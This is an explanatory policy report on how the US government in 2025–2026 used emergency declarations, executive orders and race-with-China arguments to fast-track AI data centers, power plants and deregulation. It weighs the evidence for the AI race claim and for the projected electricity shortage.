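# Emergency claims about the AI race and the US fast-tracking of data centers, energy and deregulation

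## The orders and plans of 2025 and the law they use

In 2025 the United States government set out to speed up the building of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) and the power plants that supply them. Data centers are buildings full of computer servers, and those built by AI companies use a great deal of electricity. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity. Plautz and Marshall (2025), in *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, put that at more than double what San Francisco uses. President Donald Trump and his officials justified the hurry mainly by saying that the country was in a race to lead in AI, chiefly against China, and had too little electricity to win. They then moved to shorten environmental reviews, keep old power plants open, approve nuclear reactors faster and remove rules on AI.

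The word "emergency" covers three different things in these events. The first is a national emergency, which the president formally declares under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and which can open special powers that Congress wrote into other laws. The second is an emergency power that Congress gave directly to a department, which may use it whether or not the president has declared an emergency. The third is race language, in which officials describe a contest that will be lost through delay but then use ordinary law. Trump relied on ordinary law and invoked no emergency statute in the main order on data centers, Executive Order 14318 of 23 July 2025.

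### Three meanings of "emergency"

Trump issued Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He cited the National Emergencies Act and found that the country's insufficient energy supply was "an unusual and extraordinary threat".

The Act places few requirements on a president who declares an emergency. *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026), a Harvard Law School paper, describes the procedure. The president sends a proclamation to Congress, publishes it, and names the provisions of law that he or his officials will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, as Trump did in January 2026 with a notice in the Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026). Congress did not define "national emergency" in the Act or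 require particular findings. All the powers come from other statutes, in about 150 provisions by the count of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, and many of those provisions have their own conditions.

The most important agency power here is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Department order a power plant to keep running in an emergency. The department used it in 2025 to issue a series of 90-day orders. Kranz points out that these orders don't require a presidential declaration, and that a declaration alone would not be enough, because section 202(c) has its own test. Although the department cited Trump's declaration in its 2025 orders, a court could therefore strike down an order to a power plant without affecting the declaration.

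Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), has a different basis. In its opening clause, Trump relied on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and named no particular statute. The text does not contain the words "emergency", "race" or "China", although Trump did write of plans to "vault the United States further into the lead". The race language came from the people presenting the order. Plautz and Marshall quote David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who told reporters that day of a global competition and said "we want the United States to win that race". The order did not change federal agencies' statutory powers over data centers.

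### The measures in order

Most of the measures are executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies.

- 14 January 2025: President Joe Biden, in his last week in office, signed Order 14141, available as AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), and told agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers and for clean power to run them.
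- 20 January: Trump declared the national energy emergency in Order 14156.
- 23 January: Trump signed Order 14179, which is in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), making "global AI dominance" official policy and giving his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.
- 8 April: Trump signed Order 14262, the White House's *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid* (2025), and told the Energy Department to speed up its section 202(c) orders.
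- 8 April: Trump also signed Order 14261 on coal, printed in the Federal Register (2025), and asked three departments to find regions where coal power could supply AI data centers.
- 23 May: Trump signed orders on nuclear power, among them Order 14299, the White House's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), which he opened with the power needs of AI computing at military sites and national laboratories.
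- 23 July: The White House released its AI Action Plan.
- 23 July: Trump signed Order 14318 on data center permits, and in it revoked Biden's Order 14141.
- 11 December: Trump signed Order 14365, printed in the Federal Register (2025), and directed federal officials to challenge state laws on AI.

Biden had already argued in Order 14141 that the United States had to build AI infrastructure quickly enough to stay ahead of competitors who were "racing to take the lead". He told officials to look for sites where they could finish all permits by the end of 2025 and where a data center could be running by the end of 2027.

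Biden also set conditions on the faster buildout. In the AGORA text of his order, he required that new clean generation match the demand from new data centers, that AI companies pay for the infrastructure they need, and that the buildout not raise energy costs for other customers. He also called for better physical and cyber security at the laboratories that develop powerful AI, and for more work on evaluating and managing the risks of future systems. Trump left the order in force for six months. When he revoked it in July, he kept the argument from American leadership in Order 14318 but dropped these conditions.

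On 26 August 2026, Trump declared another national emergency, this time over foreign-made equipment in the electric grid. *Grid Security Redux* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that he cited the growth of data centers and AI among the reasons an attack or supply failure would now do more damage. The emergency restricts what utilities may buy and install, which shows that a declaration can slow construction as well as speed it up.

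### How AI came into the energy emergency

Trump's energy emergency declaration of January 2025 never names AI. It is mostly about high energy prices, hostile foreign actors who target American energy infrastructure, and state policies in the Northeast and on the West Coast. The closest it comes to AI is a prediction that the situation would soon get much worse because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". Some reporters still put that passage near the center of the order. The E&E News article *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* described the declaration as being about the needs of "a booming technology industry" and the military.

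Trump himself made the connection the next day, 21 January, when he announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The venture planned to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, promised to help "through emergency declarations, because we have an emergency". He said the companies would need a lot of electricity and that he would make it easy for them to generate it at their own plants. He named China as a competitor and said he wanted the technology to stay in the United States.

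Trump (2025) went further on 23 January in *Remarks to the World Economic Forum*, delivered by video to business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He claimed that the country needed double its current energy for AI to become as big as he wanted, in a field that would be "very competitive with China and others". He proposed that companies build a generating plant beside each data center. They would not have to connect to the grid, and they could burn any fuel they liked and keep coal on site as a backup. Under an emergency declaration, he said, "I can get the approvals done myself", without years of waiting. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported this as a plan to use the energy emergency for data centers with their own power plants.

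That overstated the law. Nothing in the National Emergencies Act allows a president to issue permits personally. In Order 14156, Trump told the heads of agencies to use whatever lawful emergency authorities they had, which leaves each approval with the agency that Congress put in charge of it. But the two speeches are better evidence of what he wanted than the declaration's text. They show that within three days of declaring an energy emergency, Trump was presenting it as a way to build power plants for AI. He also spoke of future "declarations", in the plural, but none of the later orders in the 2025 list declares an emergency for AI.

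Trump began Order 14262, issued on 8 April 2025, with a surge in electricity demand and named AI data centers as one cause. He cited the national energy emergency in the next section and turned to section 202(c), the power over old plants, in the one after that. Section 202(c) depends on neither the AI argument nor the emergency declaration, though a reader of the order could easily conclude that the three form a single legal chain.

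The nuclear orders of May 2025 use the language of defense. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), Trump told the Energy Secretary to designate AI data centers as critical defense facilities if they are at the department's own sites or operate in coordination with those sites. Trump repeated his offer to let companies build private power plants a year after his video address to Davos. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump's AI deal for Silicon Valley*, reported that he attended Davos in person on 21 January 2026 and invited technology companies to build their own nuclear plants.

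### The AI Action Plan

The White House put the race at the front of its Action Plan, describing the country on the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. The plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security.

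Plautz and Marshall list infrastructure proposals that include faster permits for data centers, construction on federal land, and changes to electricity markets. Officials also wanted to keep existing power plants on the grid and give priority to "reliable dispatchable power sources", meaning plants such as coal and gas stations whose output an operator can raise on demand. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said officials had designed the provisions so that agencies could carry them out in six months to a year.

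A plan like this has less legal force than an executive order because its recommendations take effect only when an agency, the president or Congress acts on them. Order 14318 put some of the permitting recommendations into effect the same day. Other recommendations had not yet been acted on. Tanya Das of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told Plautz and Marshall that she was waiting for the administration to add detail to its broad instructions on the grid, such as stabilizing the existing system as much as possible.

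### What an executive order can do

Ballotpedia's *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* defines executive orders as directives to executive branch officials to take or stop some action. Their force has to come from the Constitution or a statute. In the classic example of this limit, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary in 1952, during the Korean War, to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

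Trump's orders include standard clauses that acknowledge these limits, and Section 10 of Order 14318 is typical. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so they must still follow any procedure set by statute. They may spend only money that Congress has appropriated. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose permit is late cannot sue under it.

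Within those limits, a president can still change a lot. Agencies have discretion over which applications they take up first, how many staff they assign, what deadlines they set and which lawful procedures they use. They can also begin to rewrite their own regulations. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so it is quick to issue and just as easy for the next president to cancel. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, Order 14110, on his first day back in office, according to the notes to the federal code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

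### Environmental review, permits and preemption

Many of the shortcuts concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. Under NEPA, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major action, such as issuing a permit, leasing public land or making a large grant, before taking it. If the effects will be significant, the agency writes a full environmental impact statement. If it is unsure how serious they will be, it can begin with a shorter environmental assessment. It can skip both if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has already found to be normally too minor to need either.

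NEPA governs procedure, so an agency may approve a harmful project if it has studied it properly. Cutting the study short gives opponents a reason to sue, so a new categorical exclusion saves less time than it may appear to. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Plautz and Marshall that an exclusion for data centers could speed projects up but was no "silver bullet", because a court would interpret the law for itself. He also thought the administration might win many of these cases, since the Supreme Court had just ruled that agencies need not consider a project's far-reaching effects. An exclusion also usually makes no difference to a company that builds on private land with no federal permit or federal money, because there is usually no NEPA review to shorten.

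A permit is government permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. A builder who wants to fill in a protected wetland needs one from the Army Corps of Engineers under the Clean Water Act, and a plant that will emit large amounts of air pollution needs one under the Clean Air Act, usually from a state agency. The permit comes with standards that the project must meet. An official can decide faster under the same standards or can loosen the standards, and these two changes affect people who live nearby quite differently. Zoning and building permits come from local governments, which do not take orders from the president.

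State and local law gives way to federal law only through preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also reserve a whole field to the federal government. Agencies can preempt state law by regulation if Congress has given them the authority, but a president cannot do so by signing an order. Trump tried to work around this limit in his order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws. He wrote in the Federal Register text that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", but he relied on lawsuits, conditions on federal grants, requests to regulators and a proposal for legislation, all of which depend on a court, an agency or Congress agreeing with him.

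### Securitization

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes a process it calls securitization. A speaker, usually one with authority, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts measures outside normal politics to meet it. The speech alone is only a "securitizing move", which fails if the audience doesn't accept it. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Trump's Davos remarks closely fit the description of a move, since he cited a rival and a shortage and promised to set aside years of procedure. It is harder to say whether an audience accepted it. Federal agencies obeyed, but they work for the president. Congress let the energy emergency stand, but this is weak evidence of consent because, as Kranz explains, ending an emergency against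 a president's wishes in practice takes a majority large enough to override a veto. The theory also fits some of the measures better than others. The energy declaration and the section 202(c) orders are plainly exceptional powers, but Order 14318 stays inside ordinary permitting law, and calling it a measure outside normal politics would stretch the term.

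## The claim that the United States could lose an AI race to China

To justify saving time, officials had to explain why time was short, and their main explanation was China. The race sounds like a single claim, but it supports a shortcut only if five separate things are true:

- China is trying to win the same thing as the United States.
- The American lead is so short that a delay of months could lose it.
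- Whoever wins will keep a lasting advantage.
- Regulation is what slows the United States down.
- The particular shortcut saves time that affects the outcome.

By late 2026 there was good evidence that the American lead was short, but the evidence for the other four points was mixed or weak. Someone who accepts that the lead is short may still doubt that faster wetland permits will protect it. The government had also approved large sales of AI chips to Chinese companies, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim.

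### The case for urgency

White House officials opened the AI Action Plan of July 2025 by comparing AI with the space race. They wrote that it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and that to win it the country had to innovate faster than its competitors and remove rules that held companies back. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces the plan with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called victory "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) press release.

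Their best evidence was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 worked through problems in steps before answering, and it performed nearly as well as the best American models even though DeepSeek had less advanced chips. David Sacks concluded from R1 that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. Sacks thought the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" when China might not restrain its own.

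Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued that the United States could lose the AI race for lack of power plants. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) states that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has quickly built out its grid.

AI companies had been making the argument for years. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission to the White House on the Action Plan. According to Transformer, the company cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes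 to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic the broader political argument that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

The strongest argument for hurrying is that the risks are unequal. Skipping a review may do some local harm, but a rival with much better AI could gain military and economic power that the United States never wins back. Even a modest chance of that makes hurrying look prudent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to military AI, saying in a statement quoted by Lawfare that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making an AI system pursue the aims its users intend.

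### What China is trying to win

Many American accounts assume that the United States and China are both racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critique pointing out that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". Chinese policy documents give little sign that the government is racing to build AGI.

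China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to use AI across industry, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the state to a particular one. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for one large project, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably need.

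Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke reach the same conclusion in The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close, and that the leadership hasn't made it a national target. The leadership's priority is to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports.

This evidence is limited because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, Chinese leaders deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer their intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules. A secret program would leave few traces in a five-year plan. Much of the evidence also predates the AI advances of mid-2026. By September 2026, the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) was reporting that, according to foreign policy analysts, both governments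 saw the race as decisive for military, technological and economic power. The article is more recent, but analysts' views are weaker evidence than a policy document.

Chinese companies' goals are distinct from the Chinese state's. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have had far less money than American competitors. Transformer puts Zhipu's funding at around $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI.

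The critics' argument is stronger against the claim of a race to AGI than against the race the Trump administration mostly described. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", that is, the chips, data centers, models and applications that together make up an AI product. Chinese companies do compete to supply the world's AI. Many of their best models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and adapt them, and Ó héigeartaigh and Loke themselves write that such models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI set the global standard for openly available AI. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use.

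The United States and China do compete for customers and over technical standards. But this competition has no fixed end, and a company that loses a customer this year can try to win it back next year. This gives a government good reason to improve its permitting system, but much less reason to treat each month as an emergency.

### The size of the American lead

By most measures, the US lead shrank in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). One reason was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which topped a global ranking in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps with little help. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing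 AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the result, but Bloomberg's figures also show the gap narrowing.

Percentages like these are hard to translate into time. A 6% gap in test scores might take weeks or years to close, depending on how hard the remaining questions are, and gaps tend to shrink on any test that the best models have nearly mastered. Volz and Metz give a more useful estimate, reporting that Western experts generally thought in September 2026 that the leading American models were about six months ahead. *As the world debates the risks of AI*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Castillo, 2026), quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, describing the gap as "narrow and fragile".

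The United States has a clearer advantage in chips, which Volz and Metz call its one undeniable lead. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that most leading AI companies use, and the US has restricted exports of the best ones to China since 2022. Bloomberg's analysts thought the restrictions had led the two industries to develop differently. American companies spend heavily on computing to get the highest performance, while Chinese companies build models that need less computing and may accept somewhat weaker results. Whether the restrictions worked is disputed. Phenomenal World (2025), an economics publication, judged that they were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

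The short US lead is therefore the best-supported part of the race claim. But it isn't evidence that the shortcuts protected that lead, because the gap narrowed during the eighteen months after Trump began removing AI rules and speeding up construction. It might have narrowed faster without those measures, and many of them would not have had time to have an effect by then.

A country can also lose its lead when rivals copy its models. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The Austrian foreign policy institute oiip describes an intensifying contest between companies protecting their best models and others trying to replicate them at lower cost. If copying explains much of China's progress, building American data centers faster won't preserve the lead for long, because each better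 American model gives competitors something better to copy. Stronger security and limits on access would address that problem more directly than faster permitting would.

### Whether a winner would stay ahead

A six-month lead would matter a great deal if the first country to reach some level of AI could lock in its position. According to Transformer, after ChatGPT's release in 2022 some Biden officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival could catch up.

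This belief rests on the idea that AI can improve AI. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its developer can use it to build a better model, which does the research faster. A company that starts this process six months before its competitor might be years ahead in capability by the time the competitor starts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the process may already be in its early stages, given how much AI now contributes to its own engineering. They also describe how a large lead could become military power. A far more capable system might locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or run an impenetrable missile defense.

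The political scientist James Fearon objects that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligent AI would struggle to defeat. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it lasts. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports those who expect a short-lived lead more than those who expect a permanent one. oiip found that openly available models consistently caught up with the best models within months. But people still directed most AI research during that period, so the pattern may not hold once AI does most of the research.

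This premise is also a reason not to race, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The paper assumes that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power and that governments act rationally to survive. If both are true, a government that sees its rival about to win has a strong reason to stop it, by sabotage or war if necessary. The paper argues that racing therefore becomes more dangerous as the military advantage at stake grows. A supporter of racing can reply that unilateral restraint is more dangerous still, but then has to explain how the leading country gets through the final months without provoking an attack.

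The Action Plan relies on a milder idea, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards. This could produce a lasting advantage, because developers who learn to write software for one company's chips find it hard to switch. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS agreed that the United States already had leadership or leverage at almost every level of the stack. But he saw a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments were already worried about depending on American cloud companies, he wrote, and talk of dominance could give them another reason to look for alternatives.

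### Regulation and the value of saved time

Politicians in both parties believe that regulation could make the United States lose the race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican senator Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Altman said at the same hearing that the industry needed "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused AI development to work on safety, its people could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

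R1 is poor evidence that Biden's order held American companies back. DeepSeek released it the day Trump revoked the order, so the revocation could not have affected the competition up to that point. American companies stayed ahead during the fifteen months the order was in force. For R1 to support the claim, someone would have to identify work that these companies abandoned or delayed because of the order, and Sacks names none in the statement Transformer quotes.

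China also restrains its AI companies, contrary to the claim that only America does. Chinese developers must censor politically sensitive answers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that the Chinese government has been working on a general AI law since 2023, that Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025, and that Premier Li Qiang announced an international plan for AI governance later that year. Weak enforcement might make these rules less burdensome than they look. Even so, American officials arguing against rules at home could not simply assume that China had none.

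The Action Plan gives a mixed account of what slows the United States. In the AGORA text, officials say that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure fast enough, but later call the country the global leader in data center construction. Both can be true if demand is growing faster than even the leader can build, though "almost impossible" is then an exaggeration. The officials also name another bottleneck, the slow adoption of AI inside large organizations. They blame this partly on complex regulation, but also on distrust and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. Companies waiting for such standards need the government to do more.

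Even when a rule causes delay, removing it may not help a project finish sooner. Suppose a developer needs twelve months for a permit and thirty months for a grid connection, and can pursue both at once. Cutting the permit wait to six months would not speed up the project, because the developer would still wait thirty months for power. A faster permit helps only if permitting is the slowest step or if other steps can't begin without it.

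Timing weakens the argument further. Large data centers and power plants take years to plan and build, so most of the projects officials fast-tracked in 2025 could not affect which country was six months ahead in 2026, though they could affect which has more computing power in 2028 or 2030. A government can reasonably care about that, although how much computing power drives AI progress is disputed. But this concern supports steady investment over several years, which allows time to decide which reviews are worth keeping.

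Governments respond to competition with different legal methods. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in the Harvard National Security Journal, treat the European Union as a third competitor in the technology contest between the United States and China. They argue that each one's strategy depends on its constitutional powers, legal institutions and relations with private industry, and that too many commentators look only at the external threat. This helps explain the appeal of the word "emergency" in Washington, where a president can draw on many emergency provisions.

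### Chip sales to China

If AI chips are America's clearest advantage and the race is decisive, the government should be very reluctant to sell them to its rival. The Action Plan describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security", and recommends tracking the location of chips and closing gaps in the export controls.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. It allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, in the same month that it published the Action Plan. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reports that chip companies had to give the government 15% of their China revenues in return.

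Allowing sales of the H200 was a bigger step because it is a powerful chip for training and running advanced models. After a 2025 summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and officials began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

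From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export to China of 879,000 advanced chips made by Nvidia and its competitor AMD, according to totals that the House Foreign Affairs Committee later released and that Reuters reported in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips, so officials approved about a quarter. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The purpose of that review was to keep China behind, and the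 government was shortening it while also shortening domestic reviews to compete with China.

David Sacks defended the sales by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to develop its own. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This position is coherent if winning means selling the most American technology. Trump's order promoting exports of the American AI stack, which he signed on the same day as the data center order, fits this position well.

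Xi's government seems to have taken the argument about dependence seriously, because it restricted H200 imports to rely less on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. This counts against Sacks's policy in practice, because if China was going to develop its own chips anyway, American sales would mostly fill the gap until those chips were ready. On 17 November, a day after the government issued new export rules, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips.

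Both conservatives and critics of the race raised the objection. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, by the conservative think tank American Compass, recommends a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to companies based in China. It argues that Western companies have repeatedly entered the Chinese market hoping for long-term profit, but handed over their technology and lost to local firms. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the US government "has not consistently adopted a racing posture".

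The chip sales show that the government was willing to give up some of its lead for revenue, market share or a better relationship with Beijing. If it can weigh its lead against those goals, it can also weigh a few months of delay against clean air or a safer reactor. The sales don't prove that officials were insincere, because different people in an administration want different things and Trump was also negotiating with Xi over trade.

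### Criticism of the race rhetoric

Some of the criticism predates the current boom. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) examined the dangers of race language and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. In a 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race a "most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

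Critics also point out that AI companies and their investors stand to benefit from the claim. Transformer reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using it as "a sales pitch". In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing for powerful models used a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to warn that the bill would help China take the lead. These examples are good reason to ask for evidence when a company invokes China, but they don't show that the claim is false, since a company can profit from a true statement. Critics have ties to the industry too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic.

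The more serious charge is that talking about a race could create one. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China do not yet show the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, but that China may feel compelled to compete if it believes America is trying to dominate it. When the White House published the Action Plan, Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

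The historian Niall Ferguson, in a paper for the Hoover Institution (Ferguson (2026)), treats the race as real rather than a fiction. He describes two races that are barely under control, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He sees little sign of an arms control agreement, and thinks only money and physical limits are holding either race back. On this view, it matters little who started the story of a race, because each government now has to plan for the other's AI. The narrowing gap and accounts of how Washington and Beijing saw the contest by September 2026 make this argument stronger than it was a year earlier.

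Another reply comes from people who take the dangers of AI seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could later use part of it to slow down at the critical moment and make sure its systems were under control. Rendall and colleagues answer that he never explained how America would reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and that the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether such a system would be aligned. His plan depends on a government that is willing to slow down and use the time it has gained, and the Action Plan's case for speed includes nothing about when that would happen.

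## The claim that AI will cause a shortage of electricity

Officials said the United States could lose the AI race for lack of power plants. In July 2025 the Energy Department published numerical forecasts for the electric grid, the best known of which was that the risk of power outages could rise a hundredfold by 2030. That figure comes from a computer model that used a high estimate of plant closures and a low estimate of new supply. Grid planners outside the administration also expect supply to become tight in several regions before 2030, but their estimates are far smaller in most places.

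### How planners forecast a shortage

A grid must produce as much electricity as its customers use at every moment, because it can store only a little. Planners first estimate demand hour by hour for a future year, paying most attention to hot evenings and cold mornings. They then take today's power plants, remove those that owners plan to close, and add those that developers are likely to finish.

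Next they estimate how much of that supply will be available when people need it. A plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce in good conditions. But gas plants break down or lose their fuel supply in deep cold, solar panels produce nothing after dark, and a typical grid battery runs for about four hours. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards under federal oversight. Its *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) counted 30.5 gigawatts (GW) of new solar capacity ahead of that summer, but expected only 16.4 GW of it to be available at the hour of highest demand.

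Finally, planners compare supply with demand in every hour of the year. Any hour in which supply falls short is a loss-of-load hour, whether the shortfall is one megawatt or a tenth of demand. To account for the size of shortfalls, planners also measure unserved energy, the electricity that customers wanted but could not get, as a share of total demand.

The Energy Department counted a region as reliable if it had no more than 2.4 loss-of-load hours a year and no more than 0.002% of its energy unserved. The 2.4-hour limit comes from an old industry rule that allows one day of shortage in ten years. NERC uses the same two numbers as its thresholds for high risk.

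### The Energy Department's forecast

Trump requested the U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) in his April 2025 order on the grid, Executive Order 14262. The report divided the country into 23 regions and simulated each hour of 2030 under twelve different years of weather.

The analysts assumed that new data centers would add 50 GW of demand by 2030. This was the midpoint of outside projections that ran from 33 to 109 GW in the department's chart. The chart includes a low of 33 GW and a high of 68 GW that the department attributes to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, although the laboratory's own projections stop at 2028. The analysts added 51 GW for growth in all other demand. National peak demand rose by 15% in the model, from 774 to 889 GW.

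On the supply side, the analysts assumed that owners would close 104 GW of plants, including about 71 GW of coal and 25 GW of gas. This total includes plants whose owners had announced a closure but not yet formally notified the grid operator. The analysts also assumed 209 GW of new capacity, mainly 124 GW of solar, 32 GW of wind, 31 GW of batteries and 20 GW of gas. They counted only late-stage new projects, such as those with a signed agreement to connect to the grid, and acknowledged that this left "minimal capacity additions beyond 2026".

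Even with all the closures, the country's nameplate capacity would rise from 1,309 GW today to 1,415 GW in 2030. Shortages in the model still got much worse, because demand was higher and most of the new capacity depended on the weather. Averaged over the twelve weather years, loss-of-load hours rose from 8.1 a year on the current system to 817.7, which is the source of the hundredfold figure. With no closures, they rose to 269.9, about 33 times the current level.

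These two results complicate the case for keeping old plants open. Closures account for about two thirds of the shortage hours in the worst case, so keeping the plants open would help a lot, but the model would still show far more shortage than the department considers acceptable. The analysts also cautioned that delaying or canceling some of the nearest closures "may not be feasible".

### A worked example

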